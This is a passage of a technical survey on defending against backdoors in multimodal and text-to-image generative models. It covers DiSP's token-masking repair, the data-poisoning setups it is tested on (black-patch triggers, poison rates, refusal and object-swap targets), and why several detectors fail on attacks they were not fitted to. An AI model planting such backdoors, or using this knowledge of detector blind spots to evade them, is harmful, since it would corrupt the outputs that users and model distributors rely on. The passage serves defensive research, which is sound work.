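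−(1/t) Σ log p_θ(x₀ⁱ | v, p, x_t)

where the sum covers the masked positions, x₀ⁱ is the correct token at position i, and x_t is the partly masked answer. To answer a new question, the model starts with a completely masked answer and fills it in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right.

DiSP's tests use two such models, LLaDA-V and LaViDa. *LLaDA-V* (2025) combines this kind of language model with visual instruction tuning, the usual way of teaching a language model to answer questions about pictures. *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) explains that LaViDa divides each picture into four quarters and also keeps the whole picture. The same object can therefore appear in more than one set of visual tokens.

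### A black patch in the training pictures

The attacker in these tests can change the training data but not the training procedure. The default trigger is a black square of 20 by 20 pixels, placed in the upper left corner for LLaDA-V and in the centre for LaViDa. Wan and colleagues planted backdoors with three targets:

- The model refuses to answer.
- It puts a fixed marker in front of its answer.
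- It describes a dog as a boat.

The training sets for the refusal and inserted-marker backdoors were built from 1,000 examples, and the set for the boat backdoor from 500 photographs of dogs. Twenty percent of the examples were poisoned, except that LaViDa needed 40% to learn the boat backdoor reliably. Training changed only the projector. Each backdoor then worked on at least 90% of pictures with the patch and appeared on at most 2.5% of those without it.

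The defender controls the training and has the complete dataset, but doesn't know which examples are poisoned or what the trigger looks like. DiSP needs no clean reference data and no second model. Its threat model excludes attackers who tamper with the training itself, as in *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), where the attack changes the masking process.

### Scoring the visual tokens

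DiSP begins by estimating how much masking each visual token would change the model's first predictions, made while the whole answer is still masked. It measures this change as the KL divergence between the predictions before and after the visual token is masked.

Masking each token separately would require one pass through the model per token, and a picture can have hundreds of them. DiSP uses an approximation instead:

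sᵢ = ½ Δeᵢᵀ Jᵢᵀ F Jᵢ Δeᵢ, with F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

Here Δeᵢ is the difference between token i's vector and the mask's vector. The Jacobian Jᵢ describes how the scores of the possible answer words respond to small changes in token i's vector, so JᵢΔeᵢ estimates how masking the token would change those scores. The Fisher information F converts a change in the scores into an approximate KL divergence, and p is the vector of the words' current probabilities. The formula has no first-order term because the KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, when the scores don't change.

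Suppose the next word can only be "boat", with probability 0.8, or "dog", with probability 0.2. If masking the patch would lower the score of "boat" by 3 and raise that of "dog" by 1, the gap changes by 4. With two words, the formula reduces to half the product of their probabilities times the squared change in the gap, which gives ½ × 0.16 × 16 = 1.28. If masking a piece of sky would change the gap by only 0.5, the formula gives 0.02. The exact KL divergence for the patch is 1.66, so the approximation is rough, but DiSP only needs to rank the tokens.

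Even this formula is expensive to compute in full, because the model has a large vocabulary and many answer positions. DiSP therefore estimates it with m random probes:

ŝᵢ = (1/2m) Σⱼ ⟨gᵢ⁽ʲ⁾, Δeᵢ⟩²

Each probe is a random vector q⁽ʲ⁾ with mean zero and covariance F. DiSP takes its dot product with the word scores and runs one backward pass, the operation used in training to calculate gradients, to get gᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ = Jᵢᵀq⁽ʲ⁾ for every visual token at once. In the two-word example, a probe is 0.4z for "boat" and −0.4z for "dog", where z is a standard normal random number. Its dot product with the score changes is −1.6z, whose square averages 2.56, and half of that is again 1.28. Using more probes makes the estimate less variable. To save further computation, DiSP keeps only the highest-scoring words at each position.

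DiSP uses the first predictions because a model controlled by a trigger should settle on the attacker's answer from the start. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* supports this for text-only models. In three poisoned models, the trigger's influence peaked within the first eight of 128 steps for 86 to 99 of 100 prompts. By step 16, it had fallen to between 2% and 7% of its initial value.

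However, the Fisher score gives little weight in the ranking to positions where the model is almost certain, even though the backdoor should be most visible there. If the probability of "boat" were 0.99 instead of 0.8, the same change in the gap would score only 0.08. The results suggest that enough of the signal remains, at least for these backdoors.

### Masking, answering and retraining

DiSP masks the highest-scoring 30% of tokens for LLaDA-V and 50% for LaViDa. The larger share may be necessary because a patch in the centre of the picture can appear in several of LaViDa's five views. The poisoned model then answers the question with the masks in place throughout.

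For a triggered photograph of a dog, the steps are as follows.

1. The training example pairs the photograph, which has a black patch in it, with a description of a boat.
2. DiSP scores the visual tokens and masks the top 30%, which should include the patch.
3. Without the patch, the model describes a dog.
4. DiSP pairs this description with the original photograph, patch included, and puts the pair into the new training set.

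DiSP does the same for every example because the poisoned ones haven't been identified. Fine-tuning on the new set then teaches the model to give a normal answer when the patch is visible. The training signal resembles SKD-CAG's, but DiSP gets the normal answer by hiding part of the input instead of removing a known trigger.

Masking reduces accuracy somewhat. With 45% of the visual tokens masked, the poisoned LLaDA-V models kept about 89% to 91% of their score on MMMU, a test of picture-based questions in many academic subjects. At 75%, the refusal rate rose slightly, because a model may decline to answer when most of the picture is hidden, even without a trigger. The defender has to weigh these risks when choosing what share to mask, but can't measure the ASR without knowing the trigger or the poisoned examples.

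Applying the masking whenever the model is used would avoid the retraining. *PurMM*, by Zhou, Zhong and colleagues, takes a related approach for multimodal language models, removing visual tokens with abnormal attention while the model is in use. DiSP applies masking only once, to the training set, and the repaired model then receives complete images.

### Results on LLaDA-V and LaViDa

The table gives the ASR in percent on 200 triggered test pictures. Random drop deletes a fifth of the training examples at random, and pruning removes the 30% of weights closest to zero. Perfect filtering removes every poisoned example before retraining.

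| Method | LLaDA-V: refusal | LLaDA-V: marker | LLaDA-V: boat | LaViDa: refusal | LaViDa: marker | LaViDa: boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.5 | 92.5 | 94.5 | 93.5 | 93.5 | 90.0 |
| Random drop | 100.0 | 91.5 | 91.5 | 94.0 | 93.0 | 91.0 |
| Pruning | 82.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 | 90.0 | 83.0 | 92.0 |
| Perfect filtering | 95.0 | 74.5 | 78.5 | 59.5 | 0.0 | 26.0 |
| **DiSP** | **1.0** | **0.5** | **0.5** | **1.5** | **0.0** | **1.0** |

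After DiSP, the attack succeeded in at most three of 200 attempts. With samples of this size, a measured rate of 0.5% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The attacker's target appeared for no more than 1% of pictures without the trigger. By comparison, pruning made LaViDa label 12% of ordinary dog pictures as boats.

The repair did very little harm to normal use. On MMMU, the repaired LLaDA-V models scored between 47.6% and 49.4%, compared with 47.2% to 49.6% before the repair and 49.1% for a model trained on clean data. The average over six benchmarks changed by −0.12 to +0.25 points. LaViDa's MMMU scores stayed the same or rose by up to 1.9 points.

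These good scores may depend partly on how Wan and colleagues prepared the data. They had already replaced the original training answers with answers written by LLaDA-V, so DiSP replaced one set of machine-written answers with another. If people had written answers with details the model couldn't supply, rewriting would lose those details, and the model might learn less from the data.

DiSP also worked on three other triggers in LLaDA-V, all with the inserted marker as the target. It reduced the ASR from 98.5% to zero for a patch of random noise, from 95% to zero for patches in all four corners, and from 93% to 0.5% for an image blended faintly over the whole picture. The result for the blended trigger is the most surprising, because masking 30% of the tokens leaves most of the trigger visible. A few regions may activate this backdoor much more strongly than the rest, or it may need most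 of the pattern to be present.

#### Why the choice of tokens matters

Wan and colleagues repeated the repair without masking and with random masks. Clean performance changed by less than 2% in both cases, but the ASR stayed at 88% or more for all three targets. Without masking, the model repeats the attacker's answers, and fine-tuning reinforces them. Random masking probably fails because it often misses the trigger. If the patch covered a single token, masking 30% of tokens at random would hide it in only 30% of the poisoned examples and leave the attacker's answer in most of the others.

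The trigger doesn't have to rank first, though, as long as it is in the top 30% or 50%. This tolerance is useful because influence alone can be a poor sign of a trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* presents a detector, UNMASK, that also measures how much the first predictions change when each token is masked. In one of its tests, this measure alone had an AUROC of 50.3%, no better than chance. UNMASK had to combine it with a measure of how poorly each word fits the surrounding text.

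#### How much poison DiSP needs

Against the marker backdoor in LLaDA-V, DiSP kept the ASR below 3% at poisoning rates of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. The other defences generally did worse as the rate increased. Wan and colleagues suggest that more poisoned examples also give DiSP more triggered pictures with corrected answers, which it uses to suppress the backdoor.

If that is right, a very small amount of poison could be harder to remove. A set of 1,000 examples contains about 100 triggered pictures at 10%, but would contain only ten at 1%. SHADOWMASK, the attack that changes the masking process, succeeded with a 1% share in UNMASK's tests, although its training set there was much larger than 1,000 examples. It is not yet known whether ten corrected examples are enough to remove a backdoor.

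### Why removing every poisoned example was not enough

For the table's perfect-filtering row, Wan and colleagues removed every poisoned example, which no real detector could guarantee, and retrained the model on the rest. LLaDA-V's backdoors still worked on 74.5% to 95% of triggered pictures.

The result depends on which weights the retraining started from, and the DiSP paper doesn't specify this in its main text or appendix. It almost certainly started from the poisoned weights. A LLaDA-V model fine-tuned only on clean data had an ASR of zero for all three targets. If the retraining had started from the original weights, the model would never have seen the trigger paired with the attacker's answer and could hardly have learned to refuse 95% of the time.

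On this reading, the baseline tests whether further training on clean data makes a model forget a backdoor. There is little reason to expect this, because the poisoned model already answers ordinary questions well, so clean examples produce only small errors and small corrections. None of these examples contains the black patch, so training on them doesn't directly penalise the model's response to it. The backdoor may still weaken if the corrections happen to change the weights the backdoor relies on. This could be what happened in LaViDa, where the ASR fell to zero for the marker but only to 59.5% for refusal.

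The length of the retraining may matter too. DiSP retrains for a tenth as many epochs as the training that planted the backdoor. For LLaDA-V's refusal and marker backdoors, that is two epochs (about 63 updates) instead of 20 epochs. The appendix doesn't give the length of the filtering baseline's retraining. If it was equally short, longer training on clean data might have weakened the backdoors more. But DiSP's short retraining was enough to remove them, presumably because the new examples included the trigger.

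Earlier evidence supports this. An and colleagues found that fine-tuning on clean images alone left noise backdoors almost intact, and *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports that its attack survives clean fine-tuning better than ordinary data poisoning does.

Filtering works much better when the retraining starts from clean weights. The perfect-filtering baseline stands in for Believe Your Eyes (BYE), a method that Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, developed for models that write one word after another. BYE first fine-tunes a model on the suspect data. It then measures how widely the model spreads its attention over each training picture, using entropy:

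H = −Σ aₜ log aₜ

where aₜ is the share of attention on visual token t. If 576 tokens receive equal attention, H is 6.4, and if one token receives it all, H is zero. A trigger tends to draw attention to itself and lower the entropy. BYE selects the layers in which the values form two distinct groups, averages them for each example, and discards the examples in the lower group.

This filter missed up to a fifth of the poisoned examples. Even so, after another round of fine-tuning the ASR was between zero and 12.4%, compared with 77% to nearly 100% without the defence. Imperfect filtering would be unlikely to work so much better than perfect filtering if the same kind of retraining followed both. Rong and colleagues most likely restarted from weights that had never been trained on the poisoned data, which fits their description of BYE as a preprocessing step. Their models, datasets and poisoning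 rate also differed from those in DiSP's tests, so the comparison isn't exact.

Finding the poisoned data after training can therefore reveal what went wrong without repairing the model. A defender who still has the earlier weights would do better to restore them and retrain on the filtered data. DiSP's defender controls the training and would normally have these weights. In these experiments only the projector had changed, so restoring it would be easy. The perfect-filtering baseline therefore understates how well filtering would work for a defender who restored the earlier weights. DiSP's advantages are that nobody has to identify the poisoned examples and that the retraining is shorter. DiSP is more valuable if the earlier weights are lost or repeating the training would be very expensive.

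Detected examples can also help repair the model. *DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses them to train a language model to move its outputs away from those of its poisoned version. DiSP goes further by giving the model a specific answer to produce instead.

### What could carry over to text-to-image models

Nobody appears to have adapted DiSP to a text-to-image model, so what follows is inference. It would suit an organisation that fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on captioned images from outside sources and later suspects that some were poisoned, as in BadT2I. It would not help someone who only downloads finished weights, or work against EvilEdit, which leaves no poisoned training set to rewrite.

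In an adapted version, the trigger would be in the caption and the answer would be a picture. DiSP would hide the most influential words, generate a new picture, and pair it with the full caption. The scoring formula would even become simpler. If the noise prediction is treated as the centre of a bell curve with fixed variance σ², the KL divergence is the squared change in the prediction divided by 2σ², and the score becomes

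sᵢ = ‖JᵢΔeᵢ‖² / 2σ²

This would no longer shrink when the model is confident. NaviT2I's word-by-word masking already measures something similar.

Masking is the harder part to transfer. A picture usually has enough redundant detail to survive losing 30% of its tokens, but a caption doesn't. In "blonde man with glasses near the beach latte", hiding the three most influential words might remove "man" and "beach" along with "latte", and the new picture would no longer match the caption. The defender would also have to hide the words before the text encoder processes them, because the encoder can pass information about a trigger to the vectors of later words.

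The new pictures could also be a problem. DiSP replaced one machine-written answer with another, but a text-to-image version would replace photographs with generated images, and the model would learn their flaws. At T2IShield's 14 seconds per picture, regenerating a set of 10,000 would take about 39 hours on one consumer graphics card. A more practical version might use NaviT2I to select suspicious captions, hide only the most suspicious word in each, and regenerate only the pictures with those captions. If NaviT2I wrongly flagged one benign caption in nine, the false alarms would add about four hours of image generation.

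Keeping triggered inputs and correcting their outputs should transfer more easily than the masking. Fine-tuning reversal, a baseline in the SKD-CAG tests, is a simple form of this approach and worked fairly well on both backdoors. But it needs the original, unpoisoned pictures, so a defender who received an already poisoned dataset would have to generate or find replacements.

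## Detection and removal compared: requirements, costs and remaining risk

A defender's choice of method depends first on what they have access to. A customer who can only send prompts to somebody else's model can use UFID or PEPPER. Someone who runs downloaded weights can use any of the detectors, but needs to know the trigger to use SKD-CAG and needs the training data to use DiSP. The times in the table come from tests on different graphics cards, so only large differences in time are meaningful.

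| Method | What the defender needs | When it acts | Cost | Effect on benign images | What stays in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield detectors | Attention maps; triggered and benign examples for fitting | After each picture | Up to 0.04 s per prompt | False alarms only | The whole backdoor |
| DAA | Attention maps; triggered examples to set the threshold | After 5 or 6 denoising steps | 0.3–0.4 s per prompt | False alarms only | The whole backdoor |
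| NaviT2I | Internal values; benign prompts | After the first step | 1.2 s per prompt | False alarms only | The whole backdoor |
| SET | Weights and internal values; 1,000 benign prompts | After 5 steps | About 30 U-Net passes per prompt (a picture takes 50) | False alarms only | The whole backdoor |
| UFID | Outputs; benign prompts | After 4 to 15 pictures | 33–47 s per prompt | False alarms only | The whole backdoor |
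| PEPPER | Prompts; a language model | Before generation | One rewrite per prompt | Every picture changes; FID rises by 8–10 on long prompts | The whole backdoor |
| Elijah (noise triggers only) | Weights | Before deployment | One search and one round of fine-tuning | FID about 3% higher | Little: ASR falls by 96–100% |
| ReFACT, as used in T2IShield | Weights; the trigger | Once the trigger is known | 63 s per trigger | General quality unchanged on clean models; some related concepts shift | Any poisoned U-Net weights; other triggers |
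| SKD-CAG, black-image target | Weights; the trigger | Once the trigger is known | 75 epochs of training | Not measured separately | Target in 2–7% of triggered pictures; other triggers |
| TNC-Defense | To detect: noise logs and 500 benign samples. To repair: weights and a clean second model | After a flagged prompt | About 3 minutes per repair | FID up by 4–8 on three backdoors, down by 20 on one | Target in 0–4% of triggered pictures; other triggers |
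| DiSP (not tested on text-to-image models) | Weights; training data | After training | Rewriting every example, then a short retraining | Benchmark scores almost unchanged | Target in up to 1.5% of triggered tests |

### Why the headline percentages can't be ranked

The best-known figures for four of these methods look comparable, but each measures something different.

- T2IShield's 99% describes how often a trigger stops working after someone has told the defender what it is.
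- SET's 95.1% is an AUROC, so it describes how well the detector ranks prompts. On the two hardest attacks, SET probably catches only about a third of triggered prompts.
- SKD-CAG's 100% is the share of 100 pictures in which people saw no patch, for one backdoor with a known trigger.
- TNC-Defense's 98.5% is an average over five attacks for a repair that starts from a prompt already flagged.

Even two AUROCs for the same detector can differ enormously, as the results from three laboratories show. All figures are percentages.

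| Detector and attack | DAA's tests | NaviT2I's tests | SET's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield covariance, BadT2I | 50.3 | 62.1–70.7 | 99.8 |
| T2IShield covariance, IBA | 81.5 | – | 5.5 |
| UFID, Rickrolling | 98.3 | 69.1–72.9 | 37.4 |
| DAA-S, IBA | 97.5 | – | 78.3 |
| NaviT2I, EvilEdit | – | 85.5 | 70.8 |

The results vary partly because the laboratories didn't all use the same BadT2I target or the same kind of benign prompt. In the last two rows, each method scored higher in its own developers' tests than in the tests Li and colleagues ran for SET. The different conditions may explain this, or developers may take more care with their own method.

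The ranking of the detectors also changes between papers. On BadT2I, DAA-S beat the covariance detector by 11 points in DAA's tests but lost to it by 2.5 points in SET's. Differences between the highest scores from each paper therefore mostly reflect differences between their test sets.

### What BackdoorDM found

A benchmark should solve this problem by running every defence under the same conditions. Lin and colleagues did this in BackdoorDM, but they included only two defences for text-to-image models, T2IShield and textual perturbation. In the main comparison, every backdoor made Stable Diffusion v1.5 draw a cat when the prompt asked for a dog, and GPT-4o judged the pictures by answering yes-or-no questions about them.

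The next table shows the scores before and after textual perturbation, calculated from the published changes. "Rest of prompt" is the share of the other requested details that still appear when the trigger is present. "Benign accuracy" is the share of requested details that appear when the trigger is absent.

| Backdoor | ASR (%) | Rest of prompt (%) | Benign accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 96.8 → 100.0 | 5.5 → 8.3 | 83.4 → 83.6 |
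| BadT2I | 40.3 → 83.3 | 82.2 → 66.7 | 83.9 → 83.7 |
| Textual Inversion | 88.7 → 40.0 | 30.3 → 67.5 | 84.3 → 84.2 |
| EvilEdit | 61.1 → 45.0 | 85.3 → 90.0 | 83.0 → 83.2 |

The defence helped against two backdoors and apparently made the other two worse. But Lin and colleagues used only its synonym replacement, which can't remove the triggers of those other two. Rickrolling's trigger was an accented "o", and BadT2I's was a zero-width space, an invisible character. The full program also replaces look-alike letters, and with that step it had reduced Rickrolling's attack success rate to zero in its developers' tests.

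The rise for BadT2I is harder to explain. The scores after the defence are simple fractions (five sixths, two fifths, nine twentieths), which suggests they come from a much smaller sample than the scores before it. Part of the rise could therefore be due to chance.

T2IShield's results are even stranger. For all five object-replacement backdoors in its test, the published changes exactly cancel the original scores, so every score falls to zero, including benign accuracy. If those scores are right, the repaired models never drew what the prompt asked for. An evaluation error seems more likely, such as scoring missing pictures as zero. Wang and colleagues had found that ReFACT restored pictures well after Rickrolling, one of the five attacks. BackdoorDM's own test on VillanDiffusion also shows damage, but no such collapse.

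In that test, the trigger "latte coffee" produced a fixed image, and Lin and colleagues measured the mean squared error between the output and that image. The error rose from 0.001 to about 0.16 with T2IShield and 0.08 with textual perturbation. Both defences moved the output away from the target, but we can't tell from an average error how many pictures still showed it. Image quality fell sharply, with FID rising from 29 to 65 with T2IShield and to 139 with textual perturbation. Lin and colleagues call the defences' performance limited, which seems fair.

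The defences for noise triggers had mixed results. TERD made no mistakes separating triggered from clean noise on three attacks. Elijah's repair was less consistent, as measured by the rise in error, where a larger rise means a better repair. The error rose by 0.34 on BadDiffusion, its best result, but by only 0.04 on TrojDiff, and it didn't change on an attack with a nearly invisible noise pattern.

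### When triggers are rare

Nearly all of these tests use equal numbers of triggered and benign prompts, but real traffic will contain fewer triggered prompts than benign ones. On VillanDiffusion, T2IShield's covariance detector had 80.2% precision and 95.0% recall, which on a balanced test means it flagged just over 23% of benign prompts.

If one prompt in 1,000 is triggered, then among 100,000 prompts the detector catches 95 of the 100 triggered ones and flags about 23,400 of the 99,900 benign ones. Only 0.4% of its flags are correct, so an operator must check about 250 flags to find one real trigger.

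In general, if a share π of prompts is triggered, r is the recall and f the false positive rate, the share of correct flags is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The second detector in the next table is the norm detector, fitted and tested on Rickrolling. It was the most precise in T2IShield's tests, with a precision of 99.7% and a recall of 93.8%, which gives a false positive rate of about 0.28%.

| Share of prompts triggered | Correct flags, covariance detector on VillanDiffusion | Correct flags, norm detector on Rickrolling |
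|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 80% | 99.7% |
| 1 in 10 | 31% | 97% |
| 1 in 100 | 4% | 77% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 25% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.04% | 3% |

When one prompt in 1,000 contains the trigger, three out of four flags are wrong even for the better detector, which was given information about the attack in advance. For half its flags to be correct with so few triggered prompts, a detector needs a false positive rate of about 0.1%.

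Most published tests are too small to show a false-alarm rate that low. If a detector raises no false alarms on n benign prompts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-alarm rate is about 3/n. SET's tests used 500 benign prompts per attack, so even with no false alarms, the bound would have been 0.6%. Showing a rate of 0.1% or lower takes about 3,000 benign prompts with no false alarms.

T2IShield's trigger search can clear some of the false alarms automatically. Its F1 was 86.4% on a balanced test. If precision and recall were equal, and the flagged benign prompts resemble the ones in that test, the search would clear about 86% of the false alarms. It would still misidentify a harmless word as the trigger in roughly 3,200 prompts, and find the real trigger in 82. At 39 seconds each, the searches would take 11 days on the graphics card used in T2IShield's tests, compared with 16 days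 to generate the 100,000 pictures.

### How often backdoored models turn up

These calculations assume that the model has a backdoor. If it doesn't, every flag is false, so it matters how common backdoored models are.

*CLIBE* (2024) scanned 49 text-processing models from Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads a month, and flagged three. Two of the three made hardly any mistakes when tested on inputs with likely kinds of trigger, such as an unusual style or sentence structure, so those flags were probably false alarms. The researchers reported the third model to Hugging Face. Even if it was backdoored, one model in 49 is compatible with a true rate of backdoored models anywhere from 0.05% to 11%.

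*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) reports a much larger scan, of 77,974 PyTorch and Keras models from Hugging Face repositories last updated in 2025. It flagged 23 as suspicious, about 3 in 10,000. But this kind of analysis looks for unsafe behaviour when someone runs a model file. A backdoor in the weights does nothing unusual until it is triggered, so the scan could easily miss it.

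Neither scan estimates how many text-to-image models have poisoned weights, and the low counts offer little reassurance because backdoors can be quick and easy to plant. In BackdoorDM's tests, EvilEdit planted one in less than 17 seconds without training data. A survey of image models would need a reliable way to classify whole models, which doesn't yet exist for text triggers.

If backdoored models are rare, a model scanner would have the same problem with false alarms as a prompt scanner. If 3 models in 10,000 were backdoored, and a test caught them all but wrongly flagged 2% of clean models, only about 1.5% of the flagged models would be backdoored. Similarly, two of the three alarms in the CLIBE scan were probably false.

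### If the trigger is known, why not just block it?

ReFACT and SKD-CAG both need the trigger, and a defender who knows the trigger can delete it from incoming prompts instead, which is a serious objection to removal. In SKD-CAG's tests, deleting "New Trigger" would have given the model the same prompt that the teacher receives. The model would then have produced the images that the student is trained to imitate, with almost no extra computation and no risk to the weights. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues compared their method with two other retraining methods, but not with a filter.

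A filter is also easy to test and undo. An operator of an English-language service can delete zero-width spaces and replace look-alike letters without changing what users asked for. As long as every prompt passes through the filter, changing the model's weights would probably add little protection against triggers that use these characters.

General-purpose prompt filters can't replace knowing the trigger. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) reports tests of ready-made prompt scanners on backdoors in autoregressive image models, which build a picture one token at a time instead of removing noise. For each type of trigger, the researchers used 100 clean and 100 triggered prompts. A scanner for nonsense text flagged 70% of the prompts with look-alike characters, apparently because the odd letters made them look like gibberish. None of the scanners detected triggers made of common adjectives,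 which don't look unusual in an ordinary sentence.

A filter for a known trigger can miss its variants. In the EvilEdit model that Chew and colleagues tested, "pretty neko" set off the backdoor planted for "beautiful cat", so a filter for the original phrase would have let it through. A filter for IBA would have to recognise a sentence structure and would probably catch innocent sentences too. If the trigger is an everyday word like "coffee", deleting it spoils legitimate requests. Repair may handle these cases better because it can change how the model responds to many related phrases, but that needs testing with the variants themselves.

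The strongest reason to remove a backdoor, rather than rely on a filter to detect it, is that people who share a model's weights usually don't include the filter. Wang and colleagues, who developed TNC-Defense, describe a company that downloads a poisoned model, fine-tunes it on private data and builds a service on it without knowing about the backdoor. Fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor, since *Awakening the Hydra* reports that its backdoor largely survived further training. If the backdoor survives and the company shares its version of the model, the next user gets the backdoor too.

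A filter's effectiveness also depends on who controls it. The operator of a hosted service can run every prompt through the filter. Someone who runs the weights at home can switch it off, and would have a reason to if they wanted the backdoor's target output, such as forbidden content. Removal wouldn't stop that person either if they still had a copy of the poisoned weights. It protects people who receive the repaired model, but doesn't affect poisoned copies already in circulation.

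### What a detector leaves to its users

Detection has the advantage of leaving the model's weights unchanged, so an operator can simply switch off a bad detector, whereas a bad repair can damage every later picture. People who aren't allowed to change the model can also use detection. Wang and colleagues designed TNC-Defense for auditors such as government agencies or platforms that offer many companies' models.

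Detection does not change benign pictures that pass the check, but a user whose prompt is wrongly flagged gets no picture. At a false positive rate of 23%, this is worse for ordinary users than the small changes in quality that the better repairs cause.

Detection also leaves the backdoor in the model, so triggered prompts that the detector misses can still activate it. Of 1,000 triggered prompts, a detector with a recall of 95% lets 50 through, and one with a recall of a third lets about 670 through. A repair that lowers the attack success rate to 1% lets ten attacks succeed, without refusing any prompts. However, removal has this advantage only for triggers that the defender has found, while a detector has at least some chance of catching an unknown trigger.

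The time a detector adds to each prompt depends on whether it reuses the model's own computation. T2IShield and DAA read attention maps that the model computes anyway, so they add little time for a prompt that passes. NaviT2I needs extra passes through the U-Net. At 1.24 seconds per prompt, it takes as long to check 50 prompts as ReFACT takes to make one edit. Checking a million prompts on a single graphics card would take NaviT2I 14 days and UFID more than a year.

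### Using detection to supply the trigger

Removal needs a trigger and detection produces candidate triggers, so it makes sense to combine them. The combination should be judged by whether the defender recovers the trigger itself, which is a stricter test than flagging the right prompt. In Li and colleagues' tests for NDDL, T2IShield's search recovered the whole trigger in 74% to 89% of triggered prompts, depending on the trigger's form.

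An operator with a log of many prompts could do much better by comparing them. Suppose the trigger is a single word that appears in 100 of the 100,000 prompts in the earlier example. The covariance detector flags 95 of those 100. For a harmless word that also appears in 100 prompts, it should flag about 23, and rarely more than 35. The trigger would therefore be easy to spot in a list of words ranked by the share of their prompts that are flagged, even though 99.6% of the individual flags are wrong.

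This assumes that false alarms are spread evenly over the vocabulary, and they probably aren't. Words such as "portrait" might produce unusually similar attention maps and rank high without being triggers. A trigger phrase like "beautiful cat" would show up only if the operator also counted pairs of words, and a trigger based on sentence structure might not show up at all. The method also fails against an attacker who uses the trigger only once or twice.

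The operator should check each candidate trigger before acting on it. One way is to generate images from a few dozen unrelated prompts, with and without the suspected word. A real trigger should repeatedly add the same unrequested object, patch or style, while an ordinary word such as "beach" should only add a beach. The check takes minutes and should keep the operator from erasing an ordinary word.

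Once the check confirms a trigger, a filter can block it immediately, which gives the operator time to repair a copy of the model and compare it with the original on benign prompts. If the search has found only part of the trigger, SKD-CAG may still remove the backdoor, as it did in tests where it was given only one word of a two-word trigger.

TNC-Defense repairs the model from the flagged prompt without searching for the trigger, so it avoids the problem of triggers that are hard to locate. False alarms are still a problem, because a repair based on a benign prompt would train the model away from its own good picture and towards the second model's version. One such repair might do little harm, but running one for each of 23,400 false alarms would take 49 days and could produce a very different model.

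## Why many defences are fitted to known attacks

Nearly all results so far come from attacks that the defence's developers could study while building it. This is hard to avoid, because designing a detector requires some idea of what a backdoor does to a model. But a high score may show only that the defence works on those attacks, and a defender who downloads a model may face a different attack.

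### How known attacks get into a defence

The most basic way a defence becomes fitted to known attacks is through the warning sign it looks for, which developers usually find by studying poisoned models. Wang and colleagues based DAA on the slow change of the end-of-sequence token's attention map, which they noticed when comparing Rickrolling prompts with benign ones. This sign is weaker in other attacks. In their plots, BadT2I and EvilEdit prompts score closest to benign prompts, and DAA detects these two attacks worst.

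Developers may also fit the threshold or the classifier to samples of an attack. T2IShield fitted the boundary of its covariance detector to 3,000 triggered prompts made with Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion. The detector transferred between these two attacks in the cross-training test, but both attacks produce the assimilation that it measures.

SET's classifier learns only from benign prompts, but known attacks still influence its settings. Li and colleagues justify their choice of layers, scaling factors, denoising steps and number of benign prompts by the average score on the five attacks in their test. Every alternative they tried scored much lower.

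SKD-CAG's developers supply the trigger, so the success rates don't measure whether a defender would have found it. Even in the partial-trigger test, the defender started with a correct word.

A defender can adjust a badly placed threshold after seeing a few examples of a new attack, but no threshold helps if the attack doesn't produce the warning sign the defence looks for.

### The rival detectors across five attacks

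SET's comparison with other detectors is a useful test of how well detectors transfer, because it includes attacks newer than some of the detectors. Each cell gives AUROC, then accuracy, both in percent.

| Detector | Rickrolling | VillanDiffusion | BadT2I | EvilEdit | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, norm | 99.9 / 85.7 | 73.3 / 67.6 | 72.3 / 64.4 | 36.3 / 42.4 | 40.9 / 40.1 |
| T2IShield, covariance | 99.9 / 98.4 | 96.1 / 86.8 | 99.8 / 97.0 | 45.0 / 49.7 | 5.5 / 49.2 |
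| DAA-I | 84.0 / 87.9 | 74.8 / 74.1 | 87.6 / 92.1 | 79.1 / 73.1 | 72.1 / 46.8 |
| DAA-S | 96.0 / 94.3 | 82.0 / 85.5 | 97.3 / 98.0 | 76.6 / 65.0 | 78.3 / 48.6 |
| NaviT2I | 99.9 / 88.2 | 99.5 / 93.2 | 99.9 / 93.1 | 70.8 / 61.2 | 54.9 / 52.1 |
| UFID | 37.4 / 50.1 | 99.9 / 99.8 | 28.7 / 50.1 | 49.0 / 51.8 | 13.7 / 50.0 |

The covariance detector is almost perfect on Rickrolling but worse than chance on EvilEdit, and its AUROC on IBA is close to zero. UFID's AUROC ranges from 99.9% on VillanDiffusion to 13.7% on IBA. Every detector in the table has its lowest AUROC on either EvilEdit or IBA. DAA's results vary least across the attacks, but its developers chose its settings using examples of all five.

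An AUROC of 5.5% on IBA means that the covariance detector nearly always gives benign prompts higher suspicion scores than triggered ones. Reversing the scores would raise the AUROC to 94.5% on IBA but lower it to 0.1% on Rickrolling, so the defender would have to know the attack to decide whether to reverse them. Flagging both unusually high and unusually low scores would cover both attacks but cause more false alarms.

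If the IBA test had 500 benign and 500 triggered prompts, the covariance detector's 49.2% accuracy means it flagged eight more benign prompts than triggered ones.

The choice of benign prompts may explain some of the collapse on IBA. DAA's tests paired each IBA prompt with a benign version that had the same words in a more usual order, and the covariance detector had an AUROC of 81.5%. If SET's test compared IBA's unusual sentences with unrelated captions, as it did for EvilEdit, ordinary differences between the two sets of sentences could have lowered the score a lot. SET's developers also had less reason to tune rival detectors than their own.

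### Where PEPPER's developers saw T2IShield fail

Chew and colleagues are also promoting their own defence, but they tested T2IShield and UFID differently, by counting how often the attacker's target still appeared. They report that T2IShield fails on EvilEdit and Textual Inversion because assimilation doesn't occur with either attack.

The table shows their ASR in percent on 100 long prompts, measured with CLIP. It leaves out EvilEdit, which rarely worked on long prompts even without a defence.

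| Backdoor and trigger | No defence | T2IShield | UFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, first character | 50 | 0 | 55 |
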